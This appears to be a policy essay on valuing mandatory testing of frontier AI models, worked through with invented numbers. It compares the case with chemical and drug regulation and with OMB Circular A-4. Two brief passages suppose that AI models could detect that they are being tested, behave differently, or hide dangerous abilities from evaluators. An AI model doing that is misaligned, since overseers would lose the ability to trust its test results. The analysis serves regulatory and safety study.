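The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has applied this framework to a real choice between two ways of assessing chemicals. Its new assessment replaces a two-year rodent study with a five-day animal study that measures changes in gene activity. Once the chemical is in the laboratory, the new assessment takes less than a year, while the traditional process can take several years. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compared the two in scenarios with different levels of exposure, health effects, control costs and types of decision, and found the quicker assessment better in most of them.

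EPA developed the product it was evaluating. The final report, *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024), shares several authors with the original framework. The finding also depends on how accurate the five-day study is. EPA says the study's results agree closely with those of traditional animal studies, but this doesn't show that either method predicts harm to people well. AI evaluators could similarly run a quick test and a much longer one on the same models, including models already on the market, and count how often the quick test misses something the longer one finds.

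Delay prolongs people's exposure to a chemical already in use, whereas for an unreleased AI model it mainly postpones the benefits.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators can choose between a seven-day test with a sensitivity of 50% and a 30-day test with a sensitivity of 80%, both with a false-positive rate of 5%. Under the earlier assumptions of $50 billion in annual growth and ten models a year, if new models cause all of the growth, the seven-day test is worth about $50 million per model after subtracting the cost of delay, while the 30-day test loses $148 million. If new models cause only a quarter of the growth, the 30-day test is better, at $160 million compared with $122 million. The better choice can therefore depend on how much growth new models cause, even when the tests' accuracy stays the same.

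### Drugs that arrive late or never

In 1962, Congress required companies to get the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve their claims about a new drug before they could sell it. The aim was to stop patients from wasting money on drugs that didn't work. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year in 1951–62, and 16 each year in 1963–70.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed a marked fall in innovation to the cost of complying with the law. Using consumer surplus and expert ratings of drugs, he found that patients lost far more in benefits from effective drugs than they saved by avoiding waste on ineffective ones. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

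Economists have debated this estimate since McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it. Innovation might have slowed even without the law, so later researchers tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing the American industry with the British one. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* examined two cases in which the FDA made approval easier or faster. Looser rules for generic drugs discouraged some innovation, but lower prices more than made up for it, and the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought what the paper calls unprecedented net benefits. The vaccine case is extreme, because delaying a vaccine during a pandemic does more harm than delaying most other products.

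Peltzman's argument suggests that a mandate might also stop developers from building some models at all. The earlier calculation of AI delay left out this loss because it assumed that every model would still be released. The price of a test is unlikely to deter a company that spends billions of dollars on development, but the risk of a hold might. In the invented case, alarms cost $55.5 million per model on average, and a small developer might not survive a single $1 billion hold.

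### What faster review cost

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review deadlines, usually between six and ten months. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It attributed about 56,000 lost life-years to drugs that companies submitted under the Act and that later left the market for safety reasons, and called this figure an extreme upper bound on the harm. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) put the gain from faster access at $18–31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

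The upper bound may be far too low. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), the published version of the study, counted harm from reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, but many cases are never reported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug sold from 1999 to 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths from heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) instead used the records of a large Californian health plan and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. They assumed that 44% were fatal, which means at least 38,700 deaths. At 16 years of life lost per death, more than 600,000 life-years were lost to this one drug, about twice the highest estimate of the life-years saved by faster review.

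The Vioxx case shows that a single mistake can outweigh years of good decisions, and that voluntary reports can badly understate the harm. It doesn't prove that faster review did more harm than good. An FDA official dismissed the Vioxx deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the agency might have approved the drug after a slower review too.

A regulator of frontier AI would find it even harder to judge its own record. In the invented case, with ten models a year and mandatory testing, there is a 67% chance that no dangerous model would be released in a decade. If developers released every model untested, the chance would still be 37%. A decade without a dangerous release would therefore be only weak evidence that the mandate was working.

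### Setting error rates by the severity of the disease

The usual drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Statisticians call this error a false positive, but in the terms used here for AI it is a false negative, because a bad product passes. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates what the error rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

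In their model, a drug either works or has only side effects. Approving a bad drug costs each patient c₁, and rejecting a good one costs each patient c₂. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using national data on harm from medical treatment, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. For c₂, they use the severity of the disease on the same scale. Once the trial is over, the rule that minimises the expected cost is:

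approve if the probability that the drug works is above c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)

For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, this works out at only 9%. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, it is 58%. The model also chooses the size of the trial. More patients mean fewer errors, but each additional patient per group delays an effective drug, at a cost of 0.004% of what rejecting it would cost. These are some of the results, assuming a 50% prior that the drug works:

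| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best chance of approving a bad drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives optimal significance levels of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer trials and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer trials. By these estimates, the conventional 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

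The exact figures are less convincing than the principle. If the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works rises from 50% to 60%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also counts the full burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting an effective drug, although a real drug might relieve only a small part of it. If a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, c₂ would be about 0.07. For a form of pneumonia with that severity and a similarly small number of patients, the paper's best error rate is 4.5%, much closer to the conventional standard.

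Companies would also respond to a more lenient rule. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) assumes that a large trial costs $200 million. If a useless drug had a 2.5% chance of approval, a company that cared only about its average return would knowingly pay to test one if approval was worth more than $8 billion. At a 27.9% chance, approval would need to be worth only about $717 million. The paper suggests that the FDA might loosen its threshold for less lucrative drugs, where companies have less reason to test drugs they know are useless.

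### Applying these methods to AI

An AI regulator could use the same method to set error rates, but copying the drug standard would make little sense. A conventional trial that approves 2.5% of bad drugs typically rejects about 20% of good ones. An AI test with those error rates would catch 97.5% of dangerous models and hold back 20% of safe ones. At the invented 1% prior, it would be worth $182 million, slightly less than the invented test that misses 40% of dangerous models, because it would hold back so many safe ones. At a 5% prior, it would be worth $711 million, compared with $122.5 million for the invented test. A mandate could therefore reasonably set stricter limits on missed dangers for models that give more cause for concern.

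Drug regulators have more evidence for choosing a prior than evaluators of frontier models do. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on the FDA's proposals for using priors in clinical trials, supports the agency's description of a prior as information from before the study rather than a subjective belief. That information can include earlier trials of the same molecule, whereas for a frontier model it would come largely from earlier models, which GPT-6.1 Astra showed to be an unreliable guide.

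The lenient standard for pancreatic cancer is also justified because the patients who take the risk are the ones who might benefit, and they can refuse. With AI, the users get most of the benefit, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease could harm people who never used the model. Total harm from a bad drug grows roughly with the number of patients, while a single malicious user of an AI model could cause a catastrophe. High demand for a model is therefore a much weaker reason to accept missed dangers than the severity of a disease is.

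A drug company may distort a trial, but a chemical or drug can't detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as an AI model might. Error rates measured on known chemicals or drugs are therefore more likely to hold for new ones than error rates measured on known AI models are to hold for new models.

Chemicals and drugs also stay the same for long enough to make slow research worthwhile. Hagiwara and colleagues could count the benefits of a five-year test over the rest of a 20-year period because the chemical would still be in use. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so a test that took years would mostly yield information about a model that few people still used. Long studies would be worth more if evaluators learned something from them that also applied to later models, such as which dangers quick tests tend to miss.

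## How would Circular A-4 price a testing mandate?

Peltzman and the economists who followed him estimated the cost of drug approval after Congress had required it. A US agency that wanted to require tests of frontier models would have to estimate the cost of testing before issuing the rule. It would follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance on how agencies should analyse the benefits and costs of their rules.

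### Which version applies, and to what

OMB issued the circular in September 2003. In *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, Graham told senior officials that from January 2004 the circular would cover economically significant proposed rules, generally those with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year. The 2003 version stayed in force until November 2023, when the Biden administration replaced it with OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023).

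President Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), instructed OMB's director to revoke the 2023 text of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 text. He also revoked the Biden order that had begun the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). That order had raised the threshold for a full analysis to $200 million, so revoking it restored the $100 million threshold. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of OMB's companion guidance on discounting.

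The 2003 circular therefore governs, and OMB does not appear to have issued a newer one. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) summarises a November article by Leiserson and Bryant, who want OMB to stop requiring cost-benefit analysis for tax and transfer rules, which implies that the requirement still applies.

The circular applies to rules that agencies write. Congress can pass a testing statute without a regulatory analysis, and an agency can run a voluntary framework without one. Mills describes the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic about the Mythos and Fable models as the first time the US applied export controls directly to model weights, but the letter didn't need an analysis either, because a letter to one company is not a general rule.

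Circular A-4 would apply under both the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act, because both would have the Commerce Department write regulations. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The rules would cover safety frameworks, the licensing of outside auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as major. Of the two bills, only the American AI Security Act would have the government test models.

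Commerce might try to avoid the analysis. Executive Order 12866 requires it but exempts rules on military or foreign affairs functions, and Commerce could argue that the NSA's role in the reviews qualifies the rule for that exemption.

Even a thorough analysis may not determine what the rule requires. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* notes that the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health, whatever the agency's analysis for OMB shows. If Congress fixed a 30-day review of AI models, Commerce would have to impose it even if the costs exceeded the benefits. Commerce could still choose which models to cover and what access to demand. OMB also asks agencies to estimate what society loses when a law rules out the best option, so the analysis could show Congress that it had chosen the wrong length.

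### What the circular has on the value of information

In its 2003 discussion of the value of information, OMB says an agency that lacks data can postpone a rule and do research first. It advises the agency to weigh what it might learn against the costs of waiting, including harm to the public. For example, Commerce might spend a year measuring how often CAISI's tests miss known dangers before making the tests mandatory. In its draft of the 2023 revision, OMB proposed "real options" analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open, for "some situations" such as rules on endangered species. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023) argues that agencies should use it far more widely, because it makes them consider how hard a rule would be to undo. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines would leave an agency little time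 for such research.

A testing mandate produces information one model at a time, after the rule is in force. OMB does not describe extending the same method to this case, and the calculations below do not come from any published analysis. But the extension is fairly safe, because the value of a test is the harm it prevents minus the cost of holding models back, and both belong in any analysis under the circular. Commerce could report the same figures without using the term "value of information."

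### Testing as an informational measure

OMB lists standardised testing and rating systems, mandatory or voluntary, among the informational measures an agency can take when buyers know too little about a product. It often prefers these measures to product standards or bans. If the analysis doesn't clearly favour one of them, the agency should consider the least intrusive one that would work. OMB suggests that a voluntary system may be enough, because companies with good scores will want to publicise them.

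This reasoning works well for car buyers, who are safer in safer cars, but less well for buyers of frontier models. A law firm choosing an AI model has little reason to pay more for one that is less useful to people attacking someone else's network. Nobody has to publish the results of the government's voluntary reviews either, so the firm may never learn that a model scored well.

OMB also warns that some costs of informational measures are easy to overlook. People may ignore or misread the information, and companies may invest too much in whatever the measure covers. For AI tests, that overinvestment would include the effort developers spend tuning a model to the test.

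The American AI Security Act would be more than an informational measure, because a developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. Commerce should therefore price the test separately from the power to enforce its result. The test may be worth nothing without that power, as the earlier example of the developer who ignored alarms showed.

### What the agency has to count

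In the 2003 text, OMB tells agencies that slow regulatory approval may impose significant costs by holding back innovation or the adoption of new technology. The main calculation should therefore include the cost of delay, along with developers' compliance costs, the government's costs and changes in consumer surplus. OMB tells agencies to exclude transfers from both benefits and costs, so revenue that moves from a delayed developer to its rival counts as neither.

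The agency has to measure all this against a baseline, its best assessment of the world without the rule. For a testing mandate, that includes CAISI's agreements, developers' own tests and the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews. The baseline also depends on how a federal law treats those state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would federalise the three states' frontier safety laws. An agency carrying out that act should count the information lost from the state laws as a cost of the federal one.

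When a rule mostly restates what a statute already requires, OMB wants the agency to use conditions before the statute as its baseline. Otherwise Commerce could attribute the whole cost of a 30-day review to Congress and report that its own rule cost almost nothing. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice matters, the agency should consider showing results for each.

OMB generally expects the agency to analyse at least three options: its preferred option, a stricter one and a more lenient one. The agency should report the benefits and costs added by each step in strictness, as well as the totals. OMB kept this incremental approach in 2023 and warned against ranking options by the ratio of benefits to costs. In an invented example, voluntary testing yields $106.5 million in benefits per model for $10 million, and a mandate yields $184.5 million for $50 million. The mandate's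 net benefit is $38 million higher, even though voluntary testing has a much better ratio.

When an agency can't put a dollar value on benefits or costs that are likely to be important, the 2003 text calls for a threshold analysis, also known as a break-even analysis. In the 2023 text, OMB told agencies only that they "may also consider" one. The older version is therefore stricter about using the method that would probably be most useful for AI.

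The 2003 version is also stricter about cost-effectiveness analysis, which divides a rule's cost by a physical measure of what it achieves. OMB asked for this analysis in 2003 for every major rule aimed mainly at health or safety, to the extent that a valid measure exists, but dropped the requirement in 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), OMB also removed a subsection on health and safety metrics that the 2023 draft had largely kept from the 2003 version.

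Commerce could report the cost per dangerous release prevented. In the invented case, raising sensitivity from 40% to 60% prevents one more dangerous release for every 500 models. If the improvement costs $50 million per model in testing and delay, preventing one release costs $25 billion, plus $1 billion to hold and fix the dangerous model. The total of $26 billion is less than the $40 billion of harm prevented. But OMB prefers measures of final outcomes, such as lives saved, and that measure would miss the harm from a $40 billion cyberattack that killed nobody.

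### Pricing three options

Suppose Commerce compares voluntary testing with a 30-day mandate and a 60-day mandate, roughly the American AI Security Act's review without and with its extension. Their invented sensitivities are 40%, 60% and 70%, respectively. The other invented figures are unchanged: a 1% prior, $40 billion of harm, $1 billion to hold and fix a model, and a 5% false-positive rate. The formula derived earlier gives each option's value before costs.

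The last two columns subtract the cost of delay, using the earlier assumption that a 30-day lag costs $411 million per model if new models cause all the growth in AI's benefits, or $103 million if they cause a quarter of it. Voluntary testing is assumed to add no delay, because developers fit it into their preparations for release. The costs of evaluators and staff would be additional.

| Option | Value before costs | Added by this step | Net of delay, a quarter of growth | Net of delay, all growth |
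|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | $106.5 million | $106.5 million | $106.5 million | $106.5 million |
| 30-day mandate | $184.5 million | $78 million | $82 million | −$226 million |
| 60-day mandate | $223.5 million | $39 million | $18 million | −$598 million |

The third column gives the break-even cost of each step's extra testing and delay. Moving from voluntary testing to a 30-day mandate is worthwhile if it costs less than $78 million per model, and the threshold for moving from 30 days to 60 is $39 million.

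If new models cause a quarter of the growth, all three options are better than no testing, but voluntary testing is the best of them and the 60-day mandate is the worst. An agency that compared only the 60-day mandate with no testing would find a net benefit of $18 million per model and might adopt it.

The second month costs another $103 million per model but adds only ten points of sensitivity, worth $39 million. It would have to add about 26 points to pay for itself. However, the NSA would not have to use its extension for every model. Suppose that a quarter of the models had inconclusive results after 30 days, and that the whole ten-point gain came from them. If the NSA extended only those reviews, the average cost of the second month across all models would fall to about $26 million, less than the $39 million benefit. Commerce could therefore get more value from a rule about when to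 extend a review than from a fixed length.

### Break-even priors

The results so far assume a 1% prior probability of danger. Break-even analysis instead finds the priors at which a mandate is worth its cost. This table gives that range for the invented 30-day mandate.

| Cost of testing and delay per model | Compared with no testing | Compared with voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.43% to 5.4% | 0.64% to 5.4% |
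| $103 million | 0.65% to 5.1% | 1.3% to 5.1% |
| $411 million | 2.0% to 3.3% | Never |

The ranges have an upper end because a regulator who thinks danger is very likely should hold the model whatever this test shows. At a cost of $411 million, the mandate is worthwhile only if the regulator's estimate of the danger falls within a range just over one percentage point wide, even compared with no testing. Regulators who put the danger at 1% and at 4% would both reject the mandate, the first because they would release the model without this test and the second because they would hold it.

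The last row reads "never" because moving from voluntary testing to the mandate is worth at most about $304 million at any prior, which is less than the full $411 million cost of delay. Up to a prior of 3.9%, the move is worth 20% × prior × $39 billion, which rises from $78 million at a 1% prior to about $304 million. At 3.9%, a clean result from the voluntary test no longer justifies release, so that test becomes worthless. Above 3.9%, the mandated test loses value too.

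Assuming a larger harm wouldn't justify the mandate either. At a 1% prior, the step is worth at most about $314 million, which it reaches when the harm is about $158 billion. Its value is capped because the regulator can always hold the model for $1 billion. If holding a model cost more, better tests could be worth more.

The ceiling assumes that someone would hold models without a test once the danger seemed high enough. Under voluntary testing, a developer that bears little of the harm may instead release every model that passes its own test. Compared with that outcome, the mandate would justify its $411 million cost at any prior above about 5.3%, provided that the regulator also released every model with a clean result. But a regulator who believed the danger was that high would do better to hold every model and save the cost of the test. OMB asks for several options because an analysis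 that compared this mandate only with the developer's current behaviour would miss the cheaper alternative.

### How much depends on the baseline

Because the government and the companies keep many test results secret, Commerce would have to guess how good voluntary testing is and how often it changes a decision. The next table shows what the 30-day mandate could cost under four baselines, at a 1% prior. The last two columns convert that amount into days of added delay, ignoring all other costs.

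| Without the mandate | Most the mandate may cost per model | Days of delay, all growth | Days of delay, a quarter of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | $184.5 million | 13 | 54 |
| 40% sensitivity, developers act on half of the alarms | $131 million | 10 | 38 |
| 40% sensitivity, developers act on every alarm | $78 million | 6 | 23 |
| 60% sensitivity, developers act on every alarm | $0 | 0 | 0 |

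If new models cause a quarter of the growth, a mandate that adds 30 days passes under the first two baselines and fails under the others. Commerce could therefore reach either answer even if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI is. It could easily narrow the remaining disagreement by asking CAISI how many of its 40-odd evaluations led a developer to change something.

The baseline can also change while Commerce is writing the rule. Companies might improve their testing to show that a mandate is unnecessary, or CAISI might lose more of its staff. A proposal that looked too expensive in the spring could pass a cost-benefit test in the autumn if voluntary testing collapsed in between.

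The earlier estimate for a government test added to a developer's own was lower, at about $47 million, because the second test repeated much of the first and raised new false alarms. The $78 million estimate here assumes that the mandate makes testing more sensitive without raising the false-positive rate, perhaps by giving evaluators more time and deeper access. If the false-positive rate rose from 5% to about 13%, the mandate would add no value.

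### Which inputs decide the result

The 30-day mandate loses about $25 million per model compared with voluntary testing if the prior is 1%, developers always act on voluntary test results, and a quarter of the growth comes from new models. The table changes one invented input at a time to show where the loss disappears.

| Input | Value used | Value at which the mandate breaks even |
|---|---|---|
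| Prior | 1% | 1.3% |
| Harm from a dangerous release | $40 billion | $52 billion |
| Sensitivity under the mandate | 60% | 66% |
| Sensitivity of voluntary testing | 40% | 34% |
| Delay added by the mandate | 30 days | 23 days |
| Share of growth from new models | 25% | 19% |

None of these changes is large, and nobody knows most of the inputs this precisely, so an honest analyst could defend either column. Commerce controls the delay better than any other input, and the delay would already fall to 22 days if a developer spent eight of the 30 days on its own preparations.

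Two inputs that mattered a lot in the original calculation hardly matter here. The false-positive rate has no effect as long as it is the same under both options, because both then hold back the same number of safe models. Doubling the cost of holding a model from $1 billion to $2 billion lowers the value of the step by only $2 million. If Commerce's real choice is between voluntary and mandatory testing, it could therefore put less effort into estimating these two inputs and more into measuring how many additional dangerous models a mandated test would catch.

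The result also depends on which version of the circular applies. In 2003 OMB told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. If half of the $40 billion in harm fell on other countries, Commerce's main estimate would count only $20 billion, and the step to a mandate would be worth $38 million instead of $78 million. In 2023 OMB recommended the domestic focus for "many circumstances", which left agencies more room to count harm abroad.

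Discounting matters less unless the harm comes late. The 2003 text calls for results at annual rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 default was 2%. If the harm came five years after release, the $78 million step would be worth $70 million at 2%, $67 million at 3% and $55 million at 7%. A high discount rate makes the mandate look worse because most of the delay costs would fall in the first months. The effect is small for a cyberattack soon after release, but it would be larger for a downloadable model that people misused for years.

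### When a single estimate isn't enough

For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, the 2003 circular requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. The agency must assign probabilities to its uncertain inputs and calculate a distribution of net benefits, instead of just varying one input at a time.

A testing mandate could fall above or below that threshold. With ten models a year, a delay cost of $411 million per model comes to $4.1 billion a year. At $50 million per model, the cost is $500 million a year and the mandate's added value over voluntary testing is $780 million, both below the threshold. Compared with no testing, the mandate's value is above it, at more than $1.8 billion a year. Commerce would be wise to do the formal analysis either way, because the inputs are so uncertain.

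Here is a small example with invented probabilities. The mandate may raise sensitivity by 5, 20 or 35 percentage points, and a dangerous release may do $10 billion, $40 billion or $70 billion of harm. All nine combinations are equally likely, the prior is 1%, and developers hold a model after every alarm. These are the values of the step from voluntary to mandatory testing:

| Gain in sensitivity | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $40 billion | Harm of $70 billion |
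|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $4.5 million | $19.5 million | $34.5 million |
| 20 points | $18 million | $78 million | $138 million |
| 35 points | $31.5 million | $136.5 million | $241.5 million |

The average is still $78 million. If the mandate costs $50 million per model, its expected net benefit is $28 million, but its costs exceed its benefits in five of the nine combinations. A reader who saw only the average would think the case for the mandate was stronger than it is, but seeing only the five losses would probably lead them to reject a rule that is worthwhile on average. OMB generally tells agencies to assume that society is risk-neutral, which favours the average, and to explain any other assumption.

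The average stays at $78 million only because the two inputs in this example are independent. If the most harmful models were also the best at hiding their abilities from evaluators, large harms would tend to coincide with small gains in sensitivity. In the extreme case, where only the three combinations on the diagonal from bottom left to top right can occur, the average would be about $48 million, less than the mandate's $50 million cost. Varying the inputs one at a time would not reveal the effect of this correlation.

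### A cap on costs, and benefits without a price

An agency must also meet requirements that don't take a rule's benefits into account. The executive order that reinstated the 2003 circular requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. For fiscal year 2025, it required the total cost of new rules, after savings from repeals, to be well below zero, according to Daily Intake's *President Trump Issues New 10 to 1 Deregulation Order* (2025).

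At $50 million per model and ten models a year, a testing mandate would cost $500 million a year. Under a similar cap, Commerce would have to find savings at least that large elsewhere, even if the mandate prevented far more than $500 million of harm. The order exempts rules issued for a national security function, which gives Commerce another reason to present AI testing as a national security function.

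The way an agency reports benefits can have a similar effect. In January 2026, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on some health benefits of its air pollution rules while it looked for better methods. It argued that the usual figures suggested more certainty than it had. Mondaq reports that the EPA would still estimate how much pollution the rules prevented.

Commerce could make the same argument about a 1% prior and a $40 billion harm, and with more justification, because researchers have studied air pollution for decades but nobody has observed a catastrophe from a frontier model. But if it assigned a dollar value to the delay and not to the prevented harm, the mandate would appear to have costs and no benefits. Under the 2003 circular, it should then report a break-even value. For a mandate that cost $50 million per model more than voluntary testing, the break-even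 value using the invented numbers is one dangerous model in about 156, and officials would have to judge whether the real rate is higher or lower.

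## Can the calculation be done when nobody knows the probability of catastrophe?

A break-even rate of one dangerous model in 156 is useful only if we have some idea of the real rate. Nobody has observed that rate, and the size of the harm is just as uncertain. In *Value of GCR Information*, a paper on global catastrophic risks, Barrett (2017) notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity.

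The objection is that these guesses determine the answer. In the invented case, raising the prior from 0.2% to 2.5% increases the test's value from zero to $536 million, and raising it further to 10% brings the value back to zero. An analyst for or against a mandate can pick a defensible prior and harm that produce the conclusion they want. Reporting the result to the nearest million suggests knowledge that nobody has. An openly stated judgement might be better, because readers could at least see who made it.

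Much of this objection is right. But an official who allows an untested release in the invented case is acting as if the prior were below 2.5%, even if nobody states a number. The objection is weaker if the choice is the same across a range of plausible priors.

### Choosing with a range instead of a number

Suppose a regulator in the invented case knows only that the prior lies between 0.2% and 4%. The table shows the expected loss per model under three policies, before the costs of testing and delay.

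| Policy | Prior 0.2% | Prior 1% | Prior 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | $80 million | $400 million | $1,600 million |
| Hold without a test | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Test, and hold after an alarm | $83 million | $215.5 million | $712 million |

At worst, testing costs $3 million more than the best policy, compared with $888 million more for releasing every model and $920 million more for holding every model. Even if testing and delay cost $103 million per model, testing would cost at most about $106 million more than the best policy. The regulator can therefore choose the test without deciding which prior in the range is right.

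This is a small example of robust decision making, which looks for options that do tolerably well across many plausible futures. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* suggests the method to federal agencies, along with others such as α-maxmin, which gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. The post says OMB's 2003 guidance is vague about probabilities that agencies can't quantify. But these methods also require judgement, because someone has to choose α and the ends of the range. If the prior could be as high as 10%, testing could cost $705 million more than holding, even before counting the cost of delay.

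A test can change a decision only if the prior probability of danger falls within a certain range, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest odds in that range depends only on the test's error rates. For the invented test, this ratio is 28.5, which is the likelihood ratio of an alarm divided by that of a clean result. With a harm of $40 billion, the range runs from about 0.21% to 5.7%. A regulator who can place the prior in that range knows that the test has some value before subtracting its cost.

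Experts may disagree by more than a factor of 28.5. To make better use of their opinions, analysts can use structured expert judgement, in which they question experts separately, ask for ranges and give more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. But questions about AI catastrophes have no known answers, so analysts have to test the experts on other questions, and skill at those may not carry over.

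The test's estimated value also depends on how an analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose four equally credible experts put the prior at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 2.8%, so the regulator would hold the model by default and the invented test would be worth $490 million. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.32%, so the regulator would release the model by default and the test would be worth $24 million. The ordinary average is correct for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, but nine tenths of it comes from the most worried expert.

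### Building the estimate from steps

Another reply is to break the guess into parts that people can measure or argue about. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do this for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs rests on a simple calculation:

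expected harm per year = number of attempts × average chance of success × damage per success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, measures how long this takes, and the risk model adds that time to each attempt. For example, if an attacker would need 40 days with an unrestricted assistant and another 60 days to evade the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success only after 100 days, by which time many attackers would have given up. The developer then subtracts the harm expected without the assistant from the harm expected with it.

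The red team's times are measured, but the estimates of the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the damage come from expert surveys. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, "some of which are false", including that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause great harm.

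Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year, the assistant raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and each success does $10 billion of damage. The assistant then adds $100 million a year in expected harm. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer could be anywhere from $3.7 million to $2.7 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel, giving a typical range of about $15 million to $670 million. But experts who overestimate the number of attackers may also overestimate their skill, and those errors would compound.

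A safety case only has to show that the risk is below a threshold, so a developer can make it more convincing by choosing cautious inputs. Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution risks "crying wolf". In the example, setting all three inputs three times too high would raise the result from $100 million to $2.7 billion, and the developer might spend $1 billion holding back a model it should release. Cautious inputs, like cautious upper bounds on harm rates, are therefore unsuitable for calculating what a test is worth.

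### Valuing research without pricing a catastrophe

Barrett ranks measures by how much each one reduces the yearly probability of a global catastrophe per dollar, so he doesn't need to put a dollar value on catastrophe. Research may show that a different measure is better. The research is worth paying for until its cost, added to the cost of the better measure, brings the reduction per dollar back down to its level before the research.

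Here is how this might work for AI, with invented numbers. A testing mandate costs $50 million per model and reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A security programme costs the same and reduces it by either 0.1 or 0.5 points, with equal chances. Without research, officials should choose the programme, which averages 0.3 points. If research revealed the programme's true effect, they could switch to the mandate in the bad case, and the average reduction would rise to 0.35 points. At the programme's average rate of $50 million for 0.3 points, the extra 0.05 points would cost $8.3 million, so the research is worth up to that much.

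Barrett's example compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, which costs $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone, which costs $1.8 trillion but also helps after a comet impact or a nuclear war. If the analysis includes nuclear war, storing food has the better average return, and perfect information about the risks and the measures is worth $2 billion. If it leaves out nuclear war, tracking and deflecting asteroids is almost certainly better, and the information is worth $400 million.

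These figures only illustrate the method. Barrett treats an event as either a global catastrophe or not, assumes that the risks are independent and sets no limit on the budget. The lack of a budget limit may explain how information with a 0.1% chance of changing the best choice can be worth $400 million. In those rare cases, the decision-maker would switch from a $7.5 billion programme to a $1.8 trillion one, which no real agency could afford.

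How much people would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe may also depend on which other catastrophes they still face. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, society would be somewhat less willing to pay for protection against asteroids if it removed the threat of catastrophic climate change.

Barrett's method doesn't require guessing the size of the harm, but it still requires probabilities. It can show whether a mandate reduces risk more cheaply than an alternative, but not whether the mandate is worth its cost.

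### Losses with a fat tail

The invented case has a single possible harm of $40 billion. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance of a $400 billion loss and a 0.01% chance of a $4 trillion loss. Each adds another $400 million to the expected loss. A regulator who counted only the first two losses would get $800 million and release the model without a test, while one who counted all three would get $1.2 billion and hold it. The decision would depend on the 0.01% chance, which nobody can estimate well.

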